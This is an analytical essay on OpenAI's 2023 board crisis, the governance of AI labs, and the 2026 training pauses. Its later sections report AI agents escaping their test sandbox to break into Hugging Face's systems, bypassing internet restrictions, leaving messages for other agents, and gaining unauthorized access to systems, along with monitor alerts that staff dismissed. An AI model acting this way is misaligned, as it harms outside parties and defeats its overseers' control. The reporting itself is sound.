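A lawsuit would also have taken months or years. It could have frightened the directors with legal bills and bad publicity, but it could not have restored Altman before the staff left. The settlement on Tuesday night removed the firms' main reason to sue.

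Thrive had better leverage because it was leading the pending tender offer, and the buyers could still easily withdraw. It didn't need to threaten anyone, since employees could work out that the buyers had offered to pay for a company led by Altman. If the deal collapsed, employees would lose the chance to sell their shares, and they could put pressure on the board in a way that Thrive couldn't. Thrive evidently still had confidence in OpenAI afterwards, as it invested more than $1 billion in October 2024.

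### Did Microsoft reverse the decision itself?

Musk's lawsuit alleged that Microsoft had helped engineer a "coup" and seize OpenAI's board. A more modest reading is that Microsoft only made the employees' threat to leave credible. The timing doesn't show which is right, because Nadella's announcement and the first report of the employees' letter came less than seven hours apart. The directors held out for nearly two days after both.

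The best evidence is Toner's testimony, because she was one of the directors who had to decide whether to give in. According to Luciano-Adams, she said that Microsoft's involvement had "significantly increased the credibility" of the threat to leave and had given Altman more leverage. This fits the modest reading. She had some reason to stress Microsoft's part, since it is less embarrassing to lose to a trillion-dollar company than to misjudge one's own staff, but her account agrees with the regulator's. The regulator found that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, and that Altman, the executives and the staff also each played an important part.

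If Microsoft had made the same offer but most employees had been content to stay, Microsoft would have gained Altman, Brockman and a handful of researchers, and OpenAI would have had a difficult month. The directors could probably have upheld their decision, at least until Microsoft began to restrict OpenAI's supply of chips.

If Microsoft had stayed out of it, equally angry employees could still have resigned, and many would have found work easily. But they would have scattered among several companies or joined a startup with few chips and a year of rebuilding ahead. Fewer people would have signed the letter early, and the directors would have had more reason to wait. Altman might still have won, though it would probably have taken longer. The Verge reported that the board had agreed in principle on Saturday to resign, before Microsoft had announced anything. The staff's willingness to leave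 was therefore closer to essential than Microsoft's involvement, which made their threat stronger and quicker to take effect.

But the modest reading leaves out Toner's testimony that the offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the charity's mission, which is a separate point from whether the employees meant what they wrote. If Microsoft had made no offer, a director worried about reckless AI development could have believed that refusing to back down would at least slow it, because the team would break up. Given the offer, refusing might have delayed it by only a few months.

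## Would a better-prepared board have prevailed?

The four directors lost to people who controlled OpenAI's staff, money and computing power, but they also made mistakes. If a careful board would have won, other AI companies mostly need better directors. If it would have lost anyway, any AI company with a partner like Microsoft and a staff who can leave together has the same weakness, whoever sits on its board.

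Prevailing here means keeping Altman out and retaining enough staff to continue building models. Letting OpenAI collapse would not count, although Sutskever remembered Toner arguing that it could be consistent with the mission.

Within a week of Altman's firing, commentators at IMD, a Swiss business school, wrote that the affair had "an air of desperate amateurishness". Critics have since blamed the directors for giving no real explanation, having no successor committed to staying, surprising Microsoft, trusting second-hand evidence and knowing little about how boards work. The directors could have avoided most of these mistakes, but avoiding some of them would have risked alerting Altman before the vote.

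### Explaining the decision

The directors could have explained themselves after the vote without risking secrecy, and they had a 52-page memo to draw on. They would have needed Murati's agreement, since most of the memo's screenshots came from her, and more confidence that its accusations were true. If they had published a false accusation, Altman could have sued them and would have used the error to discredit the rest. Their failure to check the memo made it harder to explain the firing.

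WilmerHale, the law firm that later reviewed the affair, concluded that the board's public statement accurately described its decision and reasons. But the phrase "not consistently candid" gave employees nothing they could judge for themselves. The directors were no more specific on Sunday, when they wrote to staff that they stood by the firing as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI".

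Altman's side was much easier to understand than the board's. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup". Her account is second-hand, but employees were bound to hear Altman's version from somebody, and the board had given them very little to compare it with.

A proper explanation would probably have won over some of the undecided, but perhaps not enough. Sutskever and Murati knew the accusations better than almost anyone, and both still signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

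Many of the accusations later became public. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation that drew on internal memos and described "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Altman kept his job, but this is an imperfect test of what would have happened in 2023, because by 2026 the board supported him and some of the employees most likely to object had left.

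### Finding a successor who would stay

Murati learned of the firing on Thursday night, the same day the directors signed the document. A better-prepared board would have asked her weeks earlier whether she would run OpenAI without Altman, even if he campaigned to come back.

Asking Murati would have been risky, since she worked with Altman every day. But she was safer to ask than any other executive, because she had already given the directors much of their evidence and, by Sutskever's account, had discussed Altman's removal with him. Even a refusal would have been useful, because the directors would have learned before the vote that they had nobody to run the company.

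The directors could also have done some of the preparation openly. Boards often plan for the sudden loss of a chief executive, for example through illness. A director can ask who would take over without revealing a plan to fire anyone. David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, called selecting and evaluating the chief executive a particularly important responsibility of a charity's board. Altman could hardly have objected to a discussion of what would happen if he died suddenly.

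Failing to secure a successor was probably the directors' most damaging mistake. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) record in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that Microsoft publicly reaffirmed its commitment to OpenAI, Murati and her team on the day of the firing. If Murati had been determined to keep the job, employees who wanted Altman back would have had to campaign against a chief executive they knew and, in many cases, worked for. Instead she joined the campaign. Even if she had promised in October to take the job, she might have changed her mind after the first resignations, because she feared that the company would fall apart.

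### Warning Microsoft

Giving Microsoft several days' notice would have been reckless. Its executives dealt mainly with Altman and had little contact with the directors, so Nadella would naturally have phoned Altman. Altman would then have needed to change only one director's mind to block his removal.

Calling Nadella on Thursday evening would have been much safer. Once all four directors had signed, neither Nadella nor Altman could have stopped the firing by winning over one of them. Altman might have had an extra half-day to rally his supporters, which is a real drawback, but Nadella would have had time to hear the board's reasons before he had to respond in public.

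It is less clear that those reasons would have persuaded Nadella. One of the complaints was that Altman had let Microsoft test GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, so the directors would have been asking Nadella to support a complaint that involved his own company. Even if he had believed everything they told him, he would still have wanted to keep OpenAI's researchers away from his competitors. He would probably have offered the researchers jobs as soon as they seemed ready to leave.

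A warning might have delayed Microsoft's offer without preventing it. A delay could still have helped the board, because employees would have had to decide whether to sign the letter before they knew they could all move to Microsoft together.

### Checking the evidence first

Checking the accusations properly was the hardest thing to do in secret. The new board hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, and the firm finished its review the following March, after conducting dozens of interviews and examining more than 30,000 documents. The old directors had spent perhaps six or seven weeks on the whole decision, and they could not have interviewed dozens of people without Altman hearing about it.

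The board could have avoided this problem by suspending Altman and investigating him openly. The same four directors could have approved the suspension. They would have had a good reason not to give details during the investigation, and employees might have found it easier to wait for the result than to accept an unexplained dismissal. Murati would have been standing in for Altman rather than replacing him, which she might have preferred.

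Suspending Altman would have had its own problems. If the 2016 bylaws still applied, the directors would have had to remove him and Brockman from the board before they could suspend him by written consent, so the news would not have sounded mild. The employees' share sale was due to end in early December, and the buyers would not have wanted to pay while waiting three months to learn who would run the company. Altman could have spent those months campaigning. Market Basket's directors successfully suspended their chief executive in 2025, but they had the majority owners' support.

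Even so, suspending Altman during an investigation looks like a better plan than the one the directors chose. The biggest risk for them was that the investigation might have cleared him. But if they weren't prepared to accept that result, they were too sure of evidence they had barely checked.

### Choosing more experienced directors

Sutskever blamed the "rushed" process on inexperience. The board had three empty seats that it could have filled with more experienced people, and it had already been looking for candidates. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* reports that the board had talked to Bret Taylor, the former Salesforce executive who became its chairman after the crisis.

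New directors would have threatened the majority, however. The four would still have had a majority if one newcomer had voted against them, but two would have produced a tie. They would also have had to persuade each newcomer or keep the plan from them. Outside advisers were safer, and the directors had some, since WilmerHale interviewed "advisors to the prior Board".

Probably the most important thing an experienced director would have done differently is ask whether the staff would stay. WilmerHale found that the board "did not anticipate that its actions would destabilize the Company". A director who had anticipated this might well have advised the others not to remove Altman.

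Fried and Reiter similarly doubt that the crisis would have happened under "normal directors", appointed by people with money at risk. They are probably right, but such directors would most likely have avoided the crisis by not firing Altman. That would still have been a defeat for directors who thought they could not believe their chief executive.

### What the review and the verdict decided

According to OpenAI's summary of WilmerHale's review, the firm found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible, because a board can be free to fire someone without being obliged to. Most dismissals of chief executives probably fall into that category.

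The firm was more critical of how the directors had carried out the firing. They had acted on an "abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm attributed the firing to a "breakdown in trust" between him and the board. According to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, Altman used almost the same words at the trial, though he said he had not been trying to deceive the directors.

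According to the summary, WilmerHale also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. This list omits Altman's statements to the board itself, which were the directors' main complaint. The finding is therefore a weaker rebuttal than it first appears, since a director could object to being misled about a safety review without believing that the model was unsafe.

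Outsiders cannot check how the lawyers reached these conclusions, because OpenAI published only its own summary of the review. The summary mentions several briefings to a committee of the new board but no written report. Critics have asked for a full report, with good reason. Readers of the summary cannot tell whether WilmerHale investigated Murati's account of the safety review, or whether it believed her. The committee's chairmen, Taylor and Larry Summers, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. But the old directors had agreed to their appointment, and former directors, including Toner and McCauley, took part in the review.

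The trial did not settle whether the firing was justified either. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reported that on 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims.

Those claims were breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, meaning that Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity and making themselves rich. The jury did not have to decide whether the board was right to dismiss Altman, and because of the time limit it did not have to decide whether Musk's accusations were true. KTVU reported that Musk planned to appeal. An appeal would presumably address the time limit first, so it is unlikely to produce a ruling on the firing.

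### Toner and McCauley against the new board

Toner and McCauley (2024), two of the directors who lost, have argued that the problem was much bigger than their own mistakes. They wrote in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* (The Economist, May 2024) that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". If any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, they argued, it would have been OpenAI, because a charity controlled it and its board's job was to protect the mission. Since even that arrangement had failed, they concluded that governments needed to regulate.

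According to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024), the former board members stood by their decision to fire Altman. They cited his return to the board and the departure of senior safety-focused staff as evidence that things had since got worse.

This argument is weakest in claiming that OpenAI was the best case. Its board was formally strong because investors had no vote. But OpenAI gave employees large stakes in future profits and relied on one company for its computing power, so in practice its board may have been easier to defeat than most. A lab with several suppliers, or with staff who believed in the board, might do better. Toner and McCauley also had an obvious reason to prefer an explanation in which better directors would have lost too.

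Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist a few days later. They did not accept the two women's claims about events at OpenAI, and cited WilmerHale's finding that the firing had not arisen from safety concerns. They also said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. Marcus, who defends Toner, questions whether they wrote the reply in good faith.

Altman's behaviour towards the new directors in 2024 is weak evidence of how he treated the old ones in 2023, even if Taylor and Summers described their own experience accurately. He had just lost his job, briefly, over his candour with a board, so he had good reason to be careful with the next one.

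Their account of Altman also doesn't weaken the structural argument, because a board can be too weak to remove a chief executive whether or not he deserves it. The Star reports that the new board agreed that AI needs effective regulation, so the two sides were closer on policy than the tone of the exchange suggests.

### What legal scholars have made of it

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains the pressure more precisely. Its title comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who described how companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a clean company and make it more profitable by polluting. A shareholder with 100 of its ten million shares may dislike pollution, but she knows her decision won't affect the outcome, so she sells. Managers foresee this and start polluting before a bid is made,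 to keep the share price up and the bidder away.

In that theory shareholders are the threat, and OpenAI protected its board against them. But it had also given profit stakes to its employees and to Microsoft, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". They can hurt the company more than ordinary shareholders, who can only vote, sue or sell, because they can cripple it by withdrawing their labor or computing power.

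This explains the employees' and Microsoft's power very well but their motives less well, because employees also cared about Altman, their colleagues and, in some cases, the mission. The chapter's account of the crisis is openly speculative. Its proposed remedies also have drawbacks. For example, a company could tie employees' shares to safety targets, but safety is hard to measure, and a danger might appear only years after the shares had vested.

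The chapter does leave some room for human error. It suggests the directors may have misread the mood of the staff and Microsoft because they had no shareholders to answer to and were far from the company's daily work. Better-informed directors could have avoided that mistake.

The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita puts more weight on the need for capital. In a 2023 essay that Fried and Reiter quote, he argued that because OpenAI needed so much cash, "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". This is plausible over several years, but the need for cash matters less over the four days of the crisis, when OpenAI was not about to run out of money.

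Fried and Reiter think that directors who answer to nobody may do too much and end up harming both investors and their own mission. They see this as a danger alongside the usual worry, that such directors will do too little. Their other example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever kept control of operations and finance but agreed to let independent directors, who chose their own successors, protect the company's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The next year Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently.

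The comparison works better for the directors' weakness than for the damage they did. OpenAI's investors had a frightening weekend, but anyone who held on did extremely well, since the company's valuation rose from about $86 billion to the $852 billion that KTVU gave at the time of the trial. Fried and Reiter's claim that the firing made OpenAI less safe rests partly on the later departures of Sutskever and Murati, who might have left anyway. (They also thank Summers for comments on the paper, and he was hardly a neutral reader.)

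Ben & Jerry's is still a useful comparison because its directors lost even though they had held their powers for two decades, were not acting in a four-day panic, and were not forced to back down by a staff revolt. Unilever controlled what the licensee needed, so it could undo their decision without removing any directors. Two cases are very few, but in both, the directors had formal authority over a decision and someone else had effective control.

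### Did the board partly win?

The outgoing directors won concessions even though Altman returned. They kept D'Angelo on the board, kept Altman and Brockman off it, secured an investigation and had a say in who replaced them. Platformer argued at the time that the deal Altman got on Tuesday was worse than the one he had on the day he was fired. Fortune (2023) wrote that he had "secured a more favorable board". Both descriptions fit, because the new board was friendlier to him than the four people who had fired him but was not the one he had asked for.

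Some of these gains lasted. D'Angelo was still a director of the charity at the end of 2025, and Brockman was not. The more important ones were gone by March 2024, when the new board ended the investigation, declared its full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, Piedmont Exedra reported. At the end of 2024 she learned that the company was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of AGI.

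Better preparation would probably have helped the directors most in these negotiations. With a committed successor and a convincing explanation, they could have held out longer before the staff began to leave. They might then have obtained a written report that OpenAI had to publish, or a fixed period before Altman could rejoin the board.

Keeping Altman out altogether would have been much harder, because several hundred employees would have had to decide to stay. The directors could have influenced that decision, but they could not have removed Microsoft's interest in hiring the staff or the employees' interest in the share sale. A reasonable guess is that good preparation would have raised the board's chance of keeping him out from almost nothing to about one in four.

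## How do AI companies make comparable decisions now?

OpenAI's directors would probably find it harder to fire Sam Altman today than in 2023, and the staff could probably still force them to take him back. The rules changed in October 2025, when OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a more conventional one, but nobody has tested the new rules with a dismissal. The hard decisions of 2026 were about whether to stop training or testing AI models after something had gone wrong, and OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly not said who made those decisions.

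### Two boards instead of one

The charity is now the OpenAI Foundation, and it controls OpenAI Group, a *public benefit corporation*. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. OpenAI no longer caps investors' returns. According to OpenAI, everyone with a stake in the company now owns the same type of ordinary stock.

The Foundation holds a 26% stake and will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held 27% at the time of the restructuring, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. That left 47% for employees and other investors.

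These percentages may have changed since then. A 26% stake would be worth about $222 billion at the spring 2026 valuation of $852 billion. But in September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who think the restructuring was a major loss for the public, valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. That would be between 23% and 24% of the company at the same valuation, so new investors may have diluted the Foundation's stake a little, or the campaign may have rounded its figure.

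Control of OpenAI Group depends little on the size of a shareholder's stake. Microsoft may well own more of the company than the Foundation does, but it cannot elect any directors. The Foundation, a charity, owns a special class of shares called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI, these shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create other shares that can vote on directors.

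The California agreement and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) apply the word "sole" only to the charity's power to appoint directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* goes slightly too far in describing the charity as having the sole power to remove them too. Someone else might be able to remove a director, although the charity would still choose the replacement.

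Neither document mentions firing the chief executive. OpenAI Group's directors would presumably have to dismiss Altman. If they refused, the charity's directors could replace them with people who would. By David Schizer's account, a simple majority of the charity's board was enough only until October 2025, so the voting rule has evidently changed too. The new rule is presumably stricter, since a simple majority is already a low threshold.

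### The power to stop a release

OpenAI had first proposed to remove the charity's oversight of the business altogether. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the restructuring, and they agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. The most relevant are:

- On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
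- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the charity. It can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the charity's board but not on OpenAI Group's. He may attend all of OpenAI Group's board meetings.
- Within a year, at least one other director must also serve only on the charity's board.
- The charity must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker Class N rights.
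- OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

The mission-only rule would cover some grounds for firing a chief executive but not others. If the directors learned that he had lied about whether a model passed a safety review, they could treat this as a safety matter and ignore how firing him would affect the share price. If he had hidden his ownership of the company's startup fund, it would be hard to call that a safety matter, and they would have to weigh stockholders' interests. The directors in 2023 had complaints of both kinds. OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain points out, so it's unclear how the directors would handle such a mixture.

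Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. It had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

This is the best evidence so far that OpenAI's charity can enforce a decision. Employees have hardly any reason to resign over a delay, unlike a dismissal, because they keep their boss and their shares, and the model comes out a little later. The committee's power is therefore smaller than the power to fire Altman but probably more useful. Kolter did not say which models he meant, though, and the company may not have minded waiting much.

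Critics doubt that the charity is in charge. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. The charity's board did try in November 2023, so a better criticism is that its present directors are unlikely to try again. Transformer reported that the boards of the charity and the business were virtually identical and that the charity's directors largely defer to Altman.

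Not For Private Gain adds practical reasons for doubt. The safety committee's members are all part-time directors, and the campaign found no public sign that they have their own staff. By September 2026 OpenAI had not named a second director to serve only on the charity's board, which it had to do by late October. The two directors it added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. At the trial the chairman, Bret Taylor, called the charity a "grantmaking organization" and said that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

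The campaign is looking for faults, but it also credits OpenAI where it thinks the company has kept its word. The lack of staff is probably the most serious problem it found. A committee that meets occasionally and depends on the company for information is in much the same position as the 2023 directors, who learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media.

### Anthropic's trust, and labs with an owner

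Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than a charity, chooses some of its directors. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Their special class of stock at first let them elect one of five directors, and that number was to rise to a majority by 2027 at the latest. They can also remove the directors they elect.

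The trustees could therefore change who runs Anthropic only indirectly. They would have to appoint directors willing to fire the chief executive, and those directors would then have to do it.

By Anthropic's 2023 account, a large enough supermajority of its stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. If the trustees provoked a crisis like OpenAI's, investors could in principle respond by rewriting the trust. OpenAI's investors had no such power over the charity in 2023. A supermajority might be hard to assemble in four days, but trustees who expected to lose a later vote might back down early. OpenAI's charity is safer in this respect because only its own board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

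At some other labs, it is clearer who can remove the leader. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so its directors could not keep him out against his will. Alphabet owns all of Google DeepMind and can replace the lab's head like any other executive. Researchers might still leave in protest, but a parent company is in a much stronger position than OpenAI's board was, because it owns the computers, pays the salaries and has income from other businesses during the dispute. Market Basket's directors had similar backing when they won in 2025.

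### What companies have promised in writing

Most large AI developers have published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices of all its competitors would have scored 54%.

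Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the low marks partly reflect a demanding standard, since nuclear power has had decades to develop its rules. The gaps in decision-making are harder to excuse, because companies could have copied solutions from other industries. Many of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and the researchers often could not tell who made the final decision or could veto it. At least half the companies scored zero for having an executive responsible for risk, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors.

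A framework also shows only what a company has promised, which can be very different from what it does. OpenAI's behaviour over Astra, its most capable model in the summer of 2026, is an example. Critical is the highest level of dangerous capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to Not For Private Gain's reading of the framework, OpenAI must stop further development of a model that reaches this level, and was supposed to add suitable safeguards to the framework before any model did so. OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025.

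OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Four days earlier, the company had restarted its largest training run for future versions of Astra. It said new safeguards reduced the risk enough. They may well have, but OpenAI chose the safeguards after it needed them, and then judged for itself whether they were good enough.

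OpenAI's legally enforceable promises are narrower. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and European rules. Not For Private Gain notes that this document leaves out the promise to stop development and applies mostly to models that OpenAI has released. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework. The risk of a fine gives OpenAI a reason to write modest promises, but the amount is too small for a company worth hundreds of billions to be a strong financial reason to keep ambitious ones.

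### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's most serious incident of the year involved AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running code and using other software. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first break-in to 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. A security alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and investigators connected the alert to the attack the next day.

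On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service that it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. It told the public about this only on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

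Most of the pause probably happened in July, though news coverage often places it in August because it was announced that month. If it began on 20 July, it ended around 3 August, two weeks before the announcement. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI said in its policy newsletter that it had not paused all research, training or products.

On 7 August, OpenAI separately concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements and told a reporter the same day, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

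The second big pause came in September. On the 20th, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later decided to pause training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

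Sources disagree about when that wider pause began. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI said training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September about other incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Both dates could be right if OpenAI counts from the day it stopped the first training run and made the wider decision later that week. The word "subsequently" fits this reading.

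Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to review its own past hacking tests, and on 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three cases. Anadolu Agency dated the earliest of the tests involved to April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company then paused outside organizations' hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also stopped, for several weeks, using its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models.

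| Decision | Incident or finding | Discovery | Decision | Disclosure of the decision | Who decided | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments | Faults building up by spring | Spring | April | In the 31 August post | Not stated | Anthropic |
| OpenAI shuts down a training service and pauses some training | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | 18 August | Not stated | OpenAI; Help Net Security |
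| Anthropic halts external hacking tests | From April | Between 21 and 30 July | Late July or August | 31 August | Not stated | Anthropic |
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra | Tests by early August | 7 August | 7 August | 7 August | Not stated | Axios |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models | 20 September | Probably 20 September | 20 to 25 September | By 26 September | Not stated | Business Standard; Condon |
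| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests, date unknown | Unknown | By 28 September | 28 September, through the press | Unknown | Reuters |

The dates give the following intervals:

| Decision | Discovery to decision | Decision to disclosure | Length of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | About 1 day | 29 days | 2 weeks, or up to 39 days for the largest run |
| Anthropic, external tests | Unknown | At most 41 days | At most 41 days |
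| OpenAI, Astra | Same day | Same day | Some work still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI, September | At most 5 days | At most 6 days | 6 to 11 days |

OpenAI took longer to disclose that it had resumed training its most advanced models than to disclose that it had paused. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it disclosed on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. Outsiders who thought the pause was still in effect during those three weeks were wrong. A pause is less reassuring if the company can end it without telling anyone, even if it has good reasons to restart.

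### Quick decisions after slow discoveries

OpenAI stopped work within about a day once its security team understood in July that something was badly wrong. In 2023, the directors took weeks to decide on a dismissal. But this comparison overstates how quickly OpenAI responded, because it leaves out the time before the alert.

An agent left the first message for other agents on an internal OpenAI server on 12 May, 68 days before the alert. By late May a team at OpenAI had noticed messages like this and some forbidden internet access, but the people who later handled the security response did not know what these signs meant. Not For Private Gain recounts from OpenAI's technical report that on 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The tests crashed a server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed the tests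 a few days before the attack on Hugging Face.

The most important decision was probably the one to carry on in June, and the people who made it were responding to an incident rather than meeting as a board. Anthropic found something similar when it reviewed its training environments. Its automated monitors had flagged some as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

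OpenAI tried to fix this in August by changing what staff do when they are unsure whether an alarm is real. Its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff therefore no longer need proof of danger to stop a run, and they don't have to wait for an executive.

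The September incident was an early test of this approach, and it went only moderately well, though far better than in July. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it did not, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, which is five times the 30-minute limit, if that limit applied to this kind of alert.

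### Who decided?

In their accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic write "we paused" and "we restarted" without saying whether the board, a committee or the executives decided. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Altman defended OpenAI's August measures on X, writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". A chief executive would defend such a decision whoever had made it, so his post is weak evidence of who did.

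Management probably made most of these decisions. Several took a day or less, and they concerned particular servers and training runs that part-time directors would not know about. Under the Preparedness Framework, the internal Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it presumably assessed Astra. The charity's safety committee might have approved the larger pauses or even asked for them. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had played any part in the events leading up to the incident.

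Anthropic is more specific about one decision. In early April, its security team directed a company-wide effort to improve Anthropic's defences. The effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers onto security and related work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Someone senior must have agreed, but the initiative came from the security team, which understood the problem.

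The two companies also presented their decisions differently. Axios described them as publicly diverging, because Anthropic said on 14 August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Anthropic had probably already paused some of its training by then, since its post at the end of the month described a pause of "several weeks" that was mostly over. The companies were behaving more alike than they sounded. (Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a reason to think hard about how a pause would look.)

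Although these pauses were expensive, none led to a revolt like the one in 2023. OpenAI said that securing its research had brought "great cost and delays", and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. But employees kept their jobs, their colleagues and their chief executive, and many wanted more caution. The people who had to carry out the decisions were willing to do so, which gave whoever made them effective control. The pauses therefore don't show what would happen if OpenAI's board ordered one that Altman and the staff opposed.

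### A letter without a threat

Employees put pressure on their companies in 2026, but much more gently than in 2023. More than 1,100 AI company employees had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" when it launched in July, and SmarterX, an AI training company, later put the total at over 1,300. Anthropic described the letter as a call for greater coordination on the pace of AI development, and said that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed. Anthropic did not mention any threat to resign.

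More people signed this letter than the one that brought Altman back, but it had far less force. The 745 signers in 2023 worked for one company, wanted it to reverse one decision, and had another employer ready to hire them. The 2026 signers worked for competing companies and wanted all of them to slow down together, which no single employer could bring about. Resigning would not have helped much either, because most of the obvious alternatives were other AI companies with the same problem.

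Signing was also much safer. An employee whose bosses have signed a letter risks little by adding her name, so her signature is weaker evidence of how much she would give up for the cause. Anthropic responded to the letter by promising to say more about how it would contribute, and called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing down as soon as possible. The letter probably made it easier for executives to defend pauses they already wanted, but it could hardly have forced an unwilling company to pause.

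### Could a board fire Altman today?

In 2023 the outside directors could not act without Sutskever's vote. Altman is now the only director who is an employee or a manager, so the others would not need an insider's vote.

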